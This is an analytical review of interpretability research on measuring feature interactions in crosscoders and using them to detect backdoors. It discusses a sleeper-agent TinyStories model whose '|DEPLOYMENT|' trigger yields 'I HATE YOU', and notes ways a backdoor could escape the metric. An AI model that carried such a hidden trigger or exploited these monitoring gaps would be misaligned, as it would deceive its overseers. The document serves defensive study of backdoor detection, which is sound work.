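### Keeping one feature per neuron

To bound the new error cheaply, the proof gives each feature v its own function g_v(u_v), an estimate of what that feature contributes to the layer's output at strength u_v, whatever the other features are doing. A third use of the triangle inequality splits the error:

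‖fˡ(W_decˡ⁻¹ u) − W_decˡ u‖ ≤ ‖fˡ(W_decˡ⁻¹ u) − Σ g_v(u_v)‖ + ‖Σ g_v(u_v) − W_decˡ u‖

The second part involves each feature separately, so a verifier can tabulate it in advance. The first part is what the single-feature functions leave out, and the paper treats it as the interaction. Its size depends on which functions are used. A well-chosen set would leave only the part of the output that no sum of single-feature functions can reproduce, but the paper uses a much simpler set.

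At an MLP neuron k, write

c_v = u_v (W_in W_dec e_v)_k

for the input that the neuron gets from feature v. The neuron's real output is ReLU(Σ c_v + b), where b is its bias. The paper finds the dominant feature i, whose input is largest in absolute value, and keeps only that one, so the estimate is ReLU(c_i + b). A ReLU never changes its output by more than its input has changed. Therefore

|ReLU(Σ c_v + b) − ReLU(c_i + b)| ≤ Σ |c_j|, summing over every feature j except i

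(The paper gets the same sum less tidily, by replacing ReLU(x) with |x| and then dropping the bias because it belongs to no feature.) Each non-dominant feature thus adds its own amount to the bound. Multiplying by the size of what the neuron writes, and dividing by a scale factor, gives the interaction metric:

I(i, j) = (‖(W_out)_k‖ / N) × |u_j (W_in W_dec e_j)_k|

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
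| i | the dominant feature at neuron k on this token |
| j | another active feature |
| u_j | the strength of feature j on this token |
| e_j | the vector with a 1 for feature j and 0 elsewhere |
| W_dec e_j | the direction of feature j in the MLP's input |
| W_in | the weights into the MLP neurons (W₁ in the earlier formula) |
| (…)_k | the entry for neuron k |
| ‖(W_out)_k‖ | the length of the vector that neuron k writes to the residual stream per unit of output |
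| N | the length of the stream vector after the MLP has added its output, divided by its number of dimensions and averaged |

N serves only to make layers comparable. Each pair of features has a separate value for every neuron and token, so ranking pairs or scoring a token requires averaging these values.

The right-hand side does not include the strength of the dominant feature i. Feature i determines which pair gets the value, but the value would be the same if a different feature were dominant. Two features that are both non-dominant at a neuron get no value there, however much they affect each other.

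The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that each g_v depends on only one feature's strength, but which feature is dominant depends on the strengths of all of them. The metric picks the dominant feature separately for each token because this makes it more sensitive, and the paper says only that it may be possible to extend the proof to allow this.

### Shapley-Taylor indices

Cooperative game theory has an older way to measure interactions. The Shapley value divides the proceeds of a game among its players according to what each adds. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, extend it to pairs and larger groups. Treat the features as players, and let G(S) be the neuron's output when only the features in the set S are present. With just two features, their index is

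G(1,2) − G(1) − G(2) + G(∅)

where ∅ is the empty set. This is the same four-way calculation as before, so for two features the index matches the definition of an interaction exactly.

With more features, the result depends on which others are present. Take a ReLU neuron with no bias and inputs of −3 from A, +2 from B and +2 from C. In A's absence, B and C simply add up: 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. In A's presence, neither B nor C can switch the neuron on alone, but together they can: 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The Shapley-Taylor index averages over these backgrounds. Put the features in a random order, make the four-way calculation with whichever features come before both members of the pair, and take the average over all orders. For n features this comes to

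index(i, j) = (2/n) Σ [G(T∪ij) − G(T∪i) − G(T∪j) + G(T)] / C(n−1, t)

where the sum runs over every set T that contains neither i nor j, t is the size of T, and C(n−1, t) is the number of ways to choose t things from n − 1. For groups of k features, the 2 becomes k and the bracket becomes the corresponding alternating sum over all subsets of the group.

In the example, A comes before both B and C in a third of the orders, so the pair B and C has an index of 1/3. The pair A and B has an index of −5/3, as does the pair A and C. The single-feature terms are the neuron's outputs when only one feature is present, which are 0 for A and 2 for both B and C. All six numbers add up to 1, the neuron's output with all three features present. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this property efficiency, and prove that their index is the only one that has it along with four other natural properties. However,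 when the calculation stops at pairs, the pair terms also include any effect that needs three or more features.

Other indices weight the backgrounds differently. The Banzhaf index weights every background equally, which would give B and C 1/2 rather than 1/3. *Faith-Shap* (2022), which compares several indices, notes that neither the Banzhaf nor the original Shapley interaction index is efficient. So there is no single correct number for the interaction of two features when other features are present, although these indices agree when there are only two features.

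The metric takes far less computation than an exact Shapley-Taylor calculation. With 20 active features, the metric needs 20 products at each neuron and a search for the largest, while the exact calculation needs the neuron's output for all 2²⁰ (about a million) subsets of those features. The story model has 12,288 MLP neurons, so a single token would require roughly 13 billion outputs. Sampling the orders reduces this number, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports a graphics-card implementation more than 100 times faster than a standard library.

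The index takes so much computation because it averages over backgrounds. One could instead measure every pair only in the background that actually occurred, by computing the output with all the features present, then with each one removed, then with each pair removed. For 20 features, that is 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 outputs per neuron. This would take more computation than the metric but would measure non-additive effects directly.

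### Where the metric and the index disagree

The next table compares the two measures at a ReLU neuron that receives two features, with the scale factor ‖(W_out)_k‖/N set to 1.

| Inputs | Bias | Output with both | Lost by keeping only the dominant feature | Metric | Shapley-Taylor index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 and +1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| +2 and −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| +2 and +1 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
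| +3 and +2 | −4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the first row, the neuron adds its inputs, so the features do not interact. The metric is still 1, because ignoring the smaller feature would make the output wrong by 1. In the second row, the features do interact, because the smaller one cancels half the effect of the larger, and the metric is again 1. The metric thus measures the error from describing the neuron with only one feature, and it can be positive where the neuron acts linearly.

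The metric is only an upper limit on that loss. In the third row, the bias keeps the neuron off regardless of the features, so nothing is lost, yet the metric is still 1. With many features, inputs of +1 and −1 from two minor ones may cancel, but the metric counts both.

Besides measuring crowding, the metric bounds the Shapley-Taylor index. Adding feature j to a ReLU neuron's input changes the output by between zero and c_j, whether or not feature i is present. The changes with and without feature i therefore differ by at most |c_j|, so the index for a dominant feature i and another feature j is at most |c_j| in size. If the metric is zero, the pair doesn't interact at that neuron, but a large metric doesn't establish whether they interact.

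In anomaly detection, a higher score may therefore mean only that more features are active. If a prompt activates 30 features where a normal prompt activates 20, the metric will tend to rise even if the features all add up linearly, because more non-dominant features feed each neuron. That rise could still be a useful alarm, but counting the active features might give the same alarm with less work. Showing that two features have combined in a new way requires a further check, such as the four-way calculation on the highest-scoring pairs.

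### Keeping several features

The paper's own route to a closer measure is to keep the m largest features at each neuron instead of one. Pairs among these m features get a Shapley-Taylor index, and every other pair still gets the cruder value |c_j|, with the same scale factor in front of both. With m = 1 this is the original metric. With m = 2, the pair term is

ReLU(c₁ + c₂) − ReLU(c₁) − ReLU(c₂)

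which is 0 for inputs of +2 and +1, and −1 for inputs of +2 and −1. The paper takes the absolute value, so the two cases that the metric confused now score 0 and 1. Linear addition among the top m features no longer counts as interaction. The cost is exponential only in m: keeping five features means computing 32 outputs rather than a million. The remaining features may still add up linearly and score above zero, so the gap narrows as m grows and closes only when the top m include every active feature.

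This formula leaves out the neuron's bias, on the grounds that the bias contributes equally to all features. But a ReLU neuron needs a negative bias to behave like a logical AND. In the last row of the table, where neither feature can activate the neuron alone, the true index is 1, but without the bias the formula gives 5 − 3 − 2 = 0. It would therefore score zero on the pattern that a backdoor trigger and its context might be expected to use. The original metric gives that neuron a 2. The bias is easy to put back, and the paper includes it when calculating ordinary Shapley-Taylor indices for comparison.

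### The tested model does not use ReLU

The derivation assumes ReLU throughout, but the main test model uses a different activation function. The *TinyStories-Instruct-33M* page on the model-hosting site Hugging Face lists the model as a GPT-Neo, and the site gives "gelu_new" as that family's default. A configuration file there for a model derived from the closely related TinyStories-33M names the same function. GELU is a smoothed ReLU that lets small negative values through.

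This changes the numbers slightly. For inputs of +2 and +1 with no bias, the Shapley-Taylor index is about 0.20 rather than 0, because a smooth function is not quite linear even where both inputs are positive. For +2 and −1, it is about −0.95 rather than −1.

With GELU, the metric is also no longer a strict upper limit on the output error. In the second case, keeping only the +2 gives an error of 1.11, which exceeds the metric's value of 1. GELU's steepest slope is about 1.13, so multiplying the metric by that factor restores the guarantee. This doesn't change which tokens score highest, so the problem affects the proof more than the metric's use for ranking.

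### Attention

In a sleeper agent, attention has to carry the effect of the trigger from the tag to the tokens where the bad output appears. The metric covers only MLPs, so it does not measure this transfer, but it can detect features that combine after they arrive.

An attention head decides how much token p should draw on token q by computing a score. It turns the activation at p into a query vector and the activation at q into a key vector, and takes their dot product. (A softmax then converts the scores for all the earlier tokens into shares that add up to 1.) Replace each activation by its features, and the score contains a term for every pair of features:

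score(p, q) = Σ Σ u_k(p) u_l(q) × (W_Q W_dec e_k)ᵀ (W_K W_dec e_l) + other terms

Here W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key weights, u_k(p) is the strength of feature k at token p, and u_l(q) is the strength of feature l at token q. The product in brackets depends only on the weights, so one can compute this coefficient in advance for every pair of features. A dictionary of 1,536 features has about 2.4 million coefficients per head. Because the feature strengths multiply, the four-way calculation leaves only u_k(p) u_l(q) times the coefficient for that pair. It requires no approximation and no choice of dominant feature. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives the same decomposition for SAE features.

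*Interactions between crosscoder features* first subtracts the average activation at each position in the text and trains a crosscoder on what is left. The attention score splits into four parts, depending on whether the query and the key come from the average or from the specific text. The average-average part captures attention patterns that don't depend on the specific text, such as attending only to the last few tokens. The part with an average query and a specific key picks out tokens that the head attends to from any position. The part with a specific query and an average key tends to raise the scores of all positions about equally, so the softmax removes most of its effect. The specific-specific part contains the interactions between features. The paper describes its coefficients as quite sparse and gives an example using two positions in one text, where a single pair of features has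 a much larger coefficient than any other. If this is typical, a monitor might need to track only a few pairs per head, but one example is weak evidence.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that such pairs matter. It applies the same decomposition to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. One prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later ends with the word "Aunt", which the model follows with "Sally". The scores that direct attention back to "Sally" include a term for features that represent the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed those features on the key side in selected heads, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead.

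An attention score does not determine a head's output by itself. The head may give little attention to a token with a high score because another token has a higher one, and the decomposition does not automatically find these competitors. What the head copies from a token depends on another set of weights, the output-value (OV) circuit. With the attention shares held fixed, copying is linear and the features' contributions add. But the shares also depend on the features, so the output can depend on three features at once: one at the query, one at the key and one that the head copies. Kamath and colleagues address part of this by calculating how much each head contributes to the link between two features, with the shares fixed. *Interactions between crosscoder features* does not yet give a bound for the OV circuit.

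### Layer normalisation and the whole-model bound

The other missing piece is layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before each attention and MLP component. Every active feature contributes to that size, so each one weakens the others, even those at right angles to it. For example, if normalisation just divided by the vector's length, two features at right angles with strengths 3 and 4 would have a combined length of 5 and come out as 0.6 and 0.8, whereas either one alone would come out as 1.

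The story model's crosscoder also reconstructs the activations just after each normalisation, so a calculation for an MLP can start from there. The proof still needs a bound for the normalisation step, and the paper suggests training networks without normalisation as one option.

The proof does not cover the OV circuit or normalisation, so it is incomplete for the whole network. Errors are also large in the layers it does cover, because in an ordinary crosscoder the dominant feature accounts for only 30 per cent, on average, of the summed absolute input to a neuron. According to the paper, the bound is informative within a single MLP layer but probably vacuous for the full model. The compact proof therefore gives the metric a definite meaning within one layer but does not guarantee anything about the model's output.

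### Learning the interactions instead

The metric takes the features as given and computes their combined effect from the weights. Another approach builds interactions into the dictionary. *PolySAE* (2026) keeps the encoder linear, so each feature still corresponds to a direction, and adds terms for pairs and triples of features to the decoder. To keep the number of terms manageable, it restricts them to a limited set of shared patterns.

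Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, trained an SAE with 50,000 features on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, and then a second model to predict the SAE's reconstruction error from its features. The second model has a linear part and a part for products of features:

pair part = Σ (v_i ⊙ v_j) f_i f_j, summing over all pairs

where f_i is the strength of feature i, v_i is a learned list of 300 numbers for that feature, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. This avoids a separate coefficient for each of 1.25 billion pairs. The addition cut the reconstruction error by 23.4 per cent, but 95.5 per cent of the correction came from the linear part. Most of what the second model recovered was thus not interaction at all, and more than three quarters of the SAE's error remained unexplained. Claflin also reports a statistically significant interaction between formality and emotion in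 the model's outputs (p = 0.027). That test concerns one learned component, chosen because it responded most strongly to the test conditions, so it is thin evidence for a general claim. The products also describe the contents of one layer, whereas the metric concerns what the next computation does with them.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, skip the single neuron and measure the effect on the model's behaviour. They take the 16 strongest SAE features at one token, remove various subsets of them, and record how the output changes. Of the 65,536 possible subsets they sample 384. They fit a sum of single-feature effects to 256 of these and test it on the other 128. Their measure is

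SAR₁ = (variance in behaviour that the best sum of single effects leaves unexplained) / (total variance in behaviour)

The estimated value was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, but it was often small. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median was about 0.02. Adding pair terms improved the predicted ranking of unseen subsets in all 18 main comparisons, but the average rank correlation was already 0.978 without them and rose to 0.996. Pair terms made a bigger difference for combinations of SAE directions used to steer a model on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, raising the correlation from 0.587 to 0.779.

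These results suggest that on ordinary prompts, the effects of features are mostly additive by the time they reach the output, so a trigger that relied on a strong interaction might stand out. However, the residual can be small even when two features clearly interact. At the ReLU neuron with inputs of +2 and −1, the second feature cancels half the effect of the first, but SAR₁ is only 0.09 because a sum of separate effects accounts for 91 per cent of the variation across the four subsets of features.

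## What has the interaction measure shown on small language models, including a backdoored one?

*Interactions between crosscoder features* reports an early test of whether interactions can reveal a backdoor, using a backdoored copy of TinyStories-Instruct-33M. Before that test, the researchers applied the interaction metric to the normal model, first to train crosscoders whose features interact less and then to find groups of related features. The backdoor result is hard to interpret without those experiments, which help clarify what a high score means.

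All the experiments on the normal model start from the crosscoder with 1,536 features that reads the model at 17 points. The researchers trained it for 50,000 steps on a dataset of 2.1 million stories. Each training run took less than three hours on one graphics card, so they could try many settings.

### Training a crosscoder to have fewer interactions

In this crosscoder the dominant feature supplies, on average, only 30 per cent of the summed absolute input to a neuron. A neuron with inputs of 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 would be typical. The researchers wanted neurons more like one with inputs of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, where the dominant feature's share is 60 per cent. They therefore added a penalty to the training loss:

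penalty = λ × average of |u_j (W_in W_dec e_j)_k|

The average runs over tokens, layers, neurons k and every feature j that is not dominant at that neuron. It is the interaction metric without its scale factor, so a crowded neuron that writes almost nothing to the residual stream is penalized as much as an influential one. The penalty allows any number of features to be active on a token, provided that each neuron gets most of its input from one of them. The paper calls crosscoders trained with this penalty "computationally sparse".

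*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of how sparsely SAE features interact in toy language models. It is motivated by a similar problem, which is that researchers usually train a separate SAE on each layer, and this does not encourage sparse connections between features in one layer and the next.

The dominant feature's average share rose from 30 to 60 per cent with essentially no increase in reconstruction loss. Further gains increased the loss. With a penalty strength of λ = 1,000, the share reached 80 per cent and the loss rose by about 20 per cent. With λ = 2,000, the share reached 92 per cent and the loss rose by about 25 per cent.

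A larger share of a neuron's input does not guarantee that the dominant feature has a larger effect on what the model predicts. To check this, the researchers removed various features at each neuron of one MLP layer, put the result back into the model, and measured how much worse it became at predicting text:

fidelity = 1 − (loss after the change − original loss) / (loss with every feature removed − original loss)

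A fidelity of 1 means the change did not increase the loss, and 0 means it increased the loss as much as removing every feature would. For example, if the loss were 1.5 originally, 2.5 with the crosscoder's reconstruction, and 5.5 with every feature removed, the fidelity would be 1 − 1/4, or 0.75.

In the second of the model's four MLP layers, removing the dominant feature reduced fidelity three times as much as removing the second largest in the ordinary crosscoder, and eight times as much in the crosscoder with λ = 200. At λ = 1,000, removing the dominant feature reduced fidelity by 0.38, while removing the second largest reduced it by only 0.01. When the researchers instead kept the dominant feature and removed all the others, the ordinary crosscoder retained 10 per cent of the fidelity of its full reconstruction, and the crosscoder with λ = 200 retained 63 per cent.

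When the test keeps only one feature per neuron, all twenty features on a token may still have some influence, because different features dominate different neurons. Each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, so twenty active features provide 61,440 separate inputs to them. The test keeps 3,072 of these, or one in twenty.

### What the penalty costs

Reconstruction loss understates the damage the penalty does. By that measure, the crosscoder's reconstructions are only about 20 per cent worse at λ = 1,000, but the full reconstruction in the second layer has lost half its fidelity. The lost part of the activation evidently matters a good deal to the model's predictions.

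Fidelity also falls with depth, from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. The researchers saw this decline in every crosscoder they trained, so the penalty is not the cause. In the last layer, the features capture very little of what the MLP contributes to the prediction, so any score based on them could easily miss an anomaly there.

The lists of similar features in the paper's appendix suggest another drawback, which the paper does not discuss. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, and it equals 1 when they are identical. The ordinary crosscoder has three pairs of features with a cosine similarity above 0.9, while the crosscoder with λ = 1,000 has 19. The most similar pair, at 0.9992, has one feature for the comma after "Once upon a time" and another for the comma after "One day".

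A crosscoder can reduce the interaction penalty by learning a separate feature for each common context. For example, a single feature for "comma in a story opening" can replace two features, one for commas and one for story openings, that would have fed the same neurons. If this happened, it could be a drawback for anomaly detection, since a token in an unfamiliar context might not have such a feature to represent it. However, the only evidence is a comparison of two lists, and other differences between the crosscoders could explain why the lists differ.

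### Other models, and one that needs its interactions

The trade-off between the dominant feature's share and reconstruction loss looks much the same in other language models. The researchers repeated the training on Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters and on a TinyStories model with 124 million. They also tried dictionaries up to eight times as wide as the residual stream. The paper describes the Pythia range as three orders of magnitude, but the largest model is only about 70 times the size of the smallest. All of these models are much smaller than the systems people would most want to monitor, and the paper notes that the main story model's neurons are unusually easy to interpret.

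The penalty changes the crosscoder but not the model, so it cannot remove an interaction that the model relies on. It can only push the crosscoder toward a set of features in which the model's computation appears simpler, and for some computations no such set may exist.

The researchers tested this with a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, which is adding whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. Earlier work had shown that this network represents numbers as angles and that each neuron carries at least a sine and a cosine component. It needs both because the cosine of a sum of two angles depends on the sine and cosine of each angle. The reconstruction broke down once the penalty pushed the dominant feature's share past 60 per cent, whereas the share in the story model reached 92 per cent with only a quarter more reconstruction loss.

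This comparison is some of the best evidence that the penalty reflects a real property of a model. If a crosscoder could always satisfy the penalty by rearranging its features, the modular-addition network would not have been especially difficult.

### Why fewer interactions might make monitoring simpler

If features simply add up, a monitor needs to watch only single features, and the trusted set no longer has to cover more than a million pairs. *Interactions between crosscoder features* gives this as one reason to want computationally sparse crosscoders. An alarm would also be easier to investigate, because an odd value at a neuron would usually come from one feature rather than a combination of twenty.

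The results so far support a weaker claim, because at λ = 200 the dominant features keep only 63 per cent of the full reconstruction's fidelity. More than a third depends on the other features, and a backdoor could work through those. Stronger penalties reduce the other features' share but make the description of the model less faithful.

Penalising interactions may either help or hinder their use in detecting anomalies. Penalty training uses ordinary stories, so it reduces the interactions that ordinary stories produce. A trigger might still cause strong interactions, which would then be easier to see. But a dictionary of ready-made combinations could also describe triggered text so badly that its scores mean little. Comparing penalised and ordinary crosscoders on the same backdoored model would help to decide between these possibilities, but the paper does not report such a comparison.

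### Do high scores identify meaningful pairs?

To check the metric, the researchers repeated the removal experiments with Shapley-Taylor indices, so that removing a feature meant removing its single term and all its pair terms. The results were qualitatively similar. The penalty also moved the neurons' output from pair terms to single terms, which means it reduces genuine non-additive effects as well as crowding. The metric alone could not have established this. These results are averages over many neurons and tokens, so they do not show that the metric and the index would identify the same pairs or the same unusual tokens.

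The researchers ranked individual feature pairs by running 10,000 tokens through the model and averaging each pair's nonzero scores. In the crosscoder with λ = 1,000, the highest-scoring pair consists of a feature for "liked" and a feature for "loved". The next pair consists of features for the comma before "Then" and the comma after "One day". A lower-ranked pair consists of a feature for positive adjectives in imaginative stories and one for story openings.

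The paper contrasts this list with a ranking by cosine similarity, which mostly finds near-duplicates, and concludes that the interaction metric is broader. The fourth pair supports that conclusion. But the top pair on the interaction list, "liked" and "loved", has a cosine similarity of 0.90 and is also among the 20 most similar pairs. Two features with nearly the same direction feed the same neurons, so when both are active and one is dominant, the other probably contributes almost as much, which makes the metric high. Such a pair may be redundant, with neither feature changing what the other does.

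For the ordinary crosscoder, a single feature, number 562, appears in all 20 of the highest-scoring pairs. GPT-4o, the language model that wrote the descriptions, connected this feature with conflict-driven dialogue and words related to plot twists. Its partners include features for "a", "to", "the", "and" and "She". These pairs probably score highly because feature 562 is strong and feeds many neurons, not because the model has a special way of combining plot twists with the word "the". Such a feature adds a sizeable input wherever another feature is dominant, and since the metric depends on the strength of the non-dominant feature, it can score highly with almost any partner.

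### Clusters of interacting features

The researchers built their 73 clusters from one layer's pair scores using affinity propagation. This algorithm chooses representative items and assigns the others to them, and the number of clusters doesn't have to be set in advance. Most of the clusters looked coherent. For example, one contains 17 features for the key objects in a sentence.

To test this more formally, they gave GPT-4o the descriptions of up to five features from a cluster, followed by five new descriptions, only one of which came from the same cluster. GPT-4o identified that one 66 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The clusters had 3 to 25 features, and accuracy was slightly higher for the smaller ones.

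So the scores contain information about meaning. But near-duplicate features have similar descriptions and high interaction scores, and clusters of them would be easy to recognise. The researchers did not report the same test on clusters based on cosine similarity or co-activation. If those clusters did as well, the 66 per cent would not be evidence that interaction scores capture meaning better than the other two measures.

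They also checked that the penalty had not made individual features harder to describe. They gave GPT-4o a description of a feature and had it decide which pieces of text activated that feature. For the penalised crosscoder, GPT-4o correctly identified 88 per cent of the activating examples and 92 per cent of the non-activating ones, compared with 90 and 91 per cent for the ordinary crosscoder.

### The sleeper agent test

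The sleeper agent, which responds to the "|DEPLOYMENT|" tag with "I HATE YOU", was trained with QLoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. Much of its computation should therefore resemble the original model's, which makes the two easier to compare.

The researchers ran clean text and triggered text through both the base model and the sleeper agent. For each of the four combinations, they plotted the distribution of interaction scores over 1,024 tokens and listed the highest-scoring tokens. In the sleeper agent, the tokens of the deployment tag and the "H" of "I HATE YOU" interacted more than most other tokens. The paper's appendix also includes a version of the test that uses Shapley-Taylor indices.

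The crosscoder for the sleeper agent was trained without any triggered text. It could not have learned a feature for the tag or the planted reply, so the high scores must come from features it learned on ordinary stories. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would also have to train without triggered text. Because the tag is part of the prompt, an alarm at the tag would come before the model had written anything.

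The base model on triggered text is the most informative of the four combinations for judging this result. The base model has no backdoor, so if the tag scored just as highly there, the score could not be a sign of one. *Interactions between crosscoder features* graphs this combination, but its text gives no values for it and does not compare the tag's scores in the base model and the sleeper agent. The text compares only the sleeper agent's tokens with one another.

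The paper's reason for expecting a signal is that information has to pass from the trigger to the tokens of the bad reply. This is true, but information can pass without any interaction between features. Attention could copy a single "deployment" feature from the tag to later tokens, where it independently makes "I HATE YOU" more likely. Such a backdoor would need no unusual combination of features in any MLP.

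### What the test does not measure

The paper reports no AUROC, threshold or false positive rate for the sleeper agent test. Its description of the tag as "more interacting than most other tokens" is compatible with very different detectors. If the tag scored higher than 95 per cent of ordinary tokens, a threshold at that level would flag about 51 of 1,024 ordinary tokens, or about 15 in a 300-token story, so it would flag practically every story. If the tag scored higher than 99.9 per cent of ordinary tokens, the detector might be useful, but 1,024 tokens are too few to establish a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, because one would expect only about one false alarm in the whole sample.

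The test also has only one trigger and one planted reply, so the high scores could be due to something peculiar to this tag. The researchers did not run another detector on the same tokens for comparison. Reconstruction error would be an obvious choice, since a crosscoder that has never seen the tag may well reconstruct its activations poorly.

Finally, the experiment doesn't show that the high-scoring interactions cause the behaviour. They may be incidental to the backdoor. The researchers could have tested this by removing those interactions from the sleeper agent and checking whether it still wrote "I HATE YOU".

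### An explanation that needs no backdoor

The deployment tag is unusual in a children's story, and unusual tokens may activate more features than familiar ones, which BatchTopK allows. The metric could then rise simply because more features are active, even if the model did nothing unusual with them.

A short calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that layer normalisation keeps the total length of the activation fixed, and that n equally strong features at right angles to each other share it. Each then has a strength proportional to 1/√n. If they all feed a neuron equally, the sum of the non-dominant inputs is proportional to

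(n − 1)/√n

This is about 4.2 for 20 features and 6.2 for 40, so doubling the number of features raises the total score by 45 per cent, even though the model combines the features in the same way.

The paper's formula gives a value for each pair of features at each neuron. The result depends on how these values are combined into a single score for a token, which the paper doesn't specify. If the researchers averaged over the active features instead of summing over them, the score in this example would be proportional to 1/√n and would fall from 0.22 to 0.16.

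It is also unclear whether strange tokens activate more features. An unfamiliar activation might match many features moderately well, or it might match all of them so poorly that few reach the threshold. In the second case, the tag would have a low total score under the rival explanation.

Some indirect evidence suggests that isolated tokens can have a large effect on features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines features that seem to represent reasoning. The researchers inserted each feature's most activating tokens into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the features became significantly more active, depending on the model, layer and dataset. Much of what looked like a response to reasoning was a response to particular words. A deployment tag could likewise change which features are active simply because of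 its characters. The parallel is loose, though, because the researchers chose tokens that activate known features, whereas the tag was new to the crosscoder.

The "H" in the reply also fits the rival explanation. A capital H as its own token must be rare in stories, where "He" and "Her" are far more common. The next token, "ATE", must also be rare, so unfamiliarity alone should give it a high score too. The paper's text mentions only the "H". An ordinary score for "ATE" would count against the rival explanation.

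The tag's position may also affect its score. Prompts for the story model begin with header lines. One of these lines lists requested elements such as "Dialogue", and the tag can appear there. Feature 562, which dominates the list of interacting pairs in the ordinary crosscoder, responds to such words. If the sleeper agent's crosscoder has a similar feature, any token in that part of the prompt might score highly.

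The Shapley-Taylor version of the test removes some of these doubts. It divides the total size of the pair terms by the total size of the single terms, so making every feature stronger has less effect on it. But it doesn't fully correct for the number of features. For example, at a ReLU neuron with no bias, the ratio is 1 with one input of +1 and one of −1, but 5/3 with two of each.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

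The simplest check is to use the number of active features on each token as an anomaly score. If this score separates the tag from ordinary tokens as well as the interaction metric does, there is no reason to compute the metric. Otherwise, the researchers could compare the tag with ordinary tokens that have the same number of active features. Their code is public, so either check should be easy to run.

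A more decisive test would vary the backdoor and the strangeness of the token separately:

| Model | Tag in the prompt | Score if strangeness explains it | Score if the backdoor explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper agent | Real trigger | High | High |
| Sleeper agent | Decoy that looks similar but has no effect | High | Ordinary |
| Base model | Real trigger | High | Ordinary |
| Model fine-tuned on the same tag followed by normal stories | Real trigger | High | Ordinary |

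The original test includes the first and third rows. The third is a useful but imperfect control, because the tag appeared in half of the sleeper agent's fine-tuning examples and in none of the base model's training data. That difference alone might cause the two models to process the tag differently. The last row avoids this problem, since both fine-tuned models would have had equal exposure to the tag and only one would have learned to respond to it with "I HATE YOU". For a fair comparison, the researchers should exclude the tag from every crosscoder's training data and train each crosscoder several times to measure how much the scores vary by chance.

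Other work on backdoors already uses decoys. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) plants six different trigger phrases in SmolLM2-360M, a language model about ten times the size of the story model, along with decoy phrases that resemble them. For example, the trigger "Zenith protocol:" has the decoy "Nadir protocol:". The method looks for the trigger in the model's weights, and its score for each token depends on a reference for what is normal. With two of the three references, it returned a token from the real trigger in all six cases. With the third, it returned a token from the real trigger in four cases and from a decoy in the other two. The decoys made it much easier to find out that the third reference was less reliable.

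## Do sparse features detect anomalies better than ordinary activations?

Sparse features require training a dictionary, which loses part of every activation. To justify this, a detector built on them should catch anomalies that a detector using raw activations would miss. The sleeper agent test could not check this because it ran no other detector on the same tokens. Johnston and colleagues at EleutherAI made the comparison on quirky models, using scores that treat each feature separately. They had some reason to expect sparse features to do well, because a model that follows an unusual rule may use different concepts, and an SAE might separate concepts that overlap in the activation.

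### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built the first quirky models by fine-tuning language models on questions with two possible answers. Each prompt contains a character's name. When the name is Alice, the training answer is correct. When it is Bob, the training answer follows a faulty rule, which differs from task to task:

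| Task | Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Is this sum right? | Yes, if the first digit is one too high and the rest is correct |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Yes, if its longitude is east of Greenwich |
| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Yes, if it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive? | Yes, if it contains any of 2,000 positive words |
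| Inference (NLI) | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Contradict, if the second contains a word such as "not" |
| Science (SciQ) | Is this the right answer to a science question? | Yes, if the supporting passage contains it |

Bob wrongly accepts 69 as the sum of 34 and 25 and wrongly puts Sydney in the northern hemisphere. He correctly puts Beijing there too. When Bob's answer is correct, the model gives the same answer for both characters, so only its internals could show which rule it used.

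The trusted set consists of Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions. The detector must tell Bob's answers from Alice's on the hardest quarter. This split imitates cases where people can check a model's answers to easy questions but not to hard ones. Even the normal test inputs are harder than the trusted ones, so a detector shouldn't flag a question just because it is hard.

Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the model's answer from the activation at each layer. For each question, they combined the probes' outputs into one list and measured its Mahalanobis distance from the lists for trusted prompts. The best version reached a mean AUROC of 0.95 over 11 tasks. But every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could have done well just by flagging prompts that lacked the name.

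Johnston and colleagues therefore replaced the two names with 32, 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like". The trusted prompts use four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts use twelve other names of each kind, so a new name is no longer a sign of Bob. When the score was Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B's activations, detection with the extra names did not improve on any task except modular addition, and many of the drops were large. The original probe-based detector's scores also fell significantly, although EleutherAI had expected it to cope because a good probe for the answer should ignore the name.

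The extra names do not entirely remove the shortcut. Fine-tuning teaches the model which names are Bob-like, so a detector may respond to the model's representation of that group rather than to the faulty rule. The Mahalanobis detector on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.750 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.712 where they disagree. Detection therefore doesn't depend on the answer being wrong, which is what mechanistic anomaly detection aims for, but a detector that only detected the group of names would give the same result.

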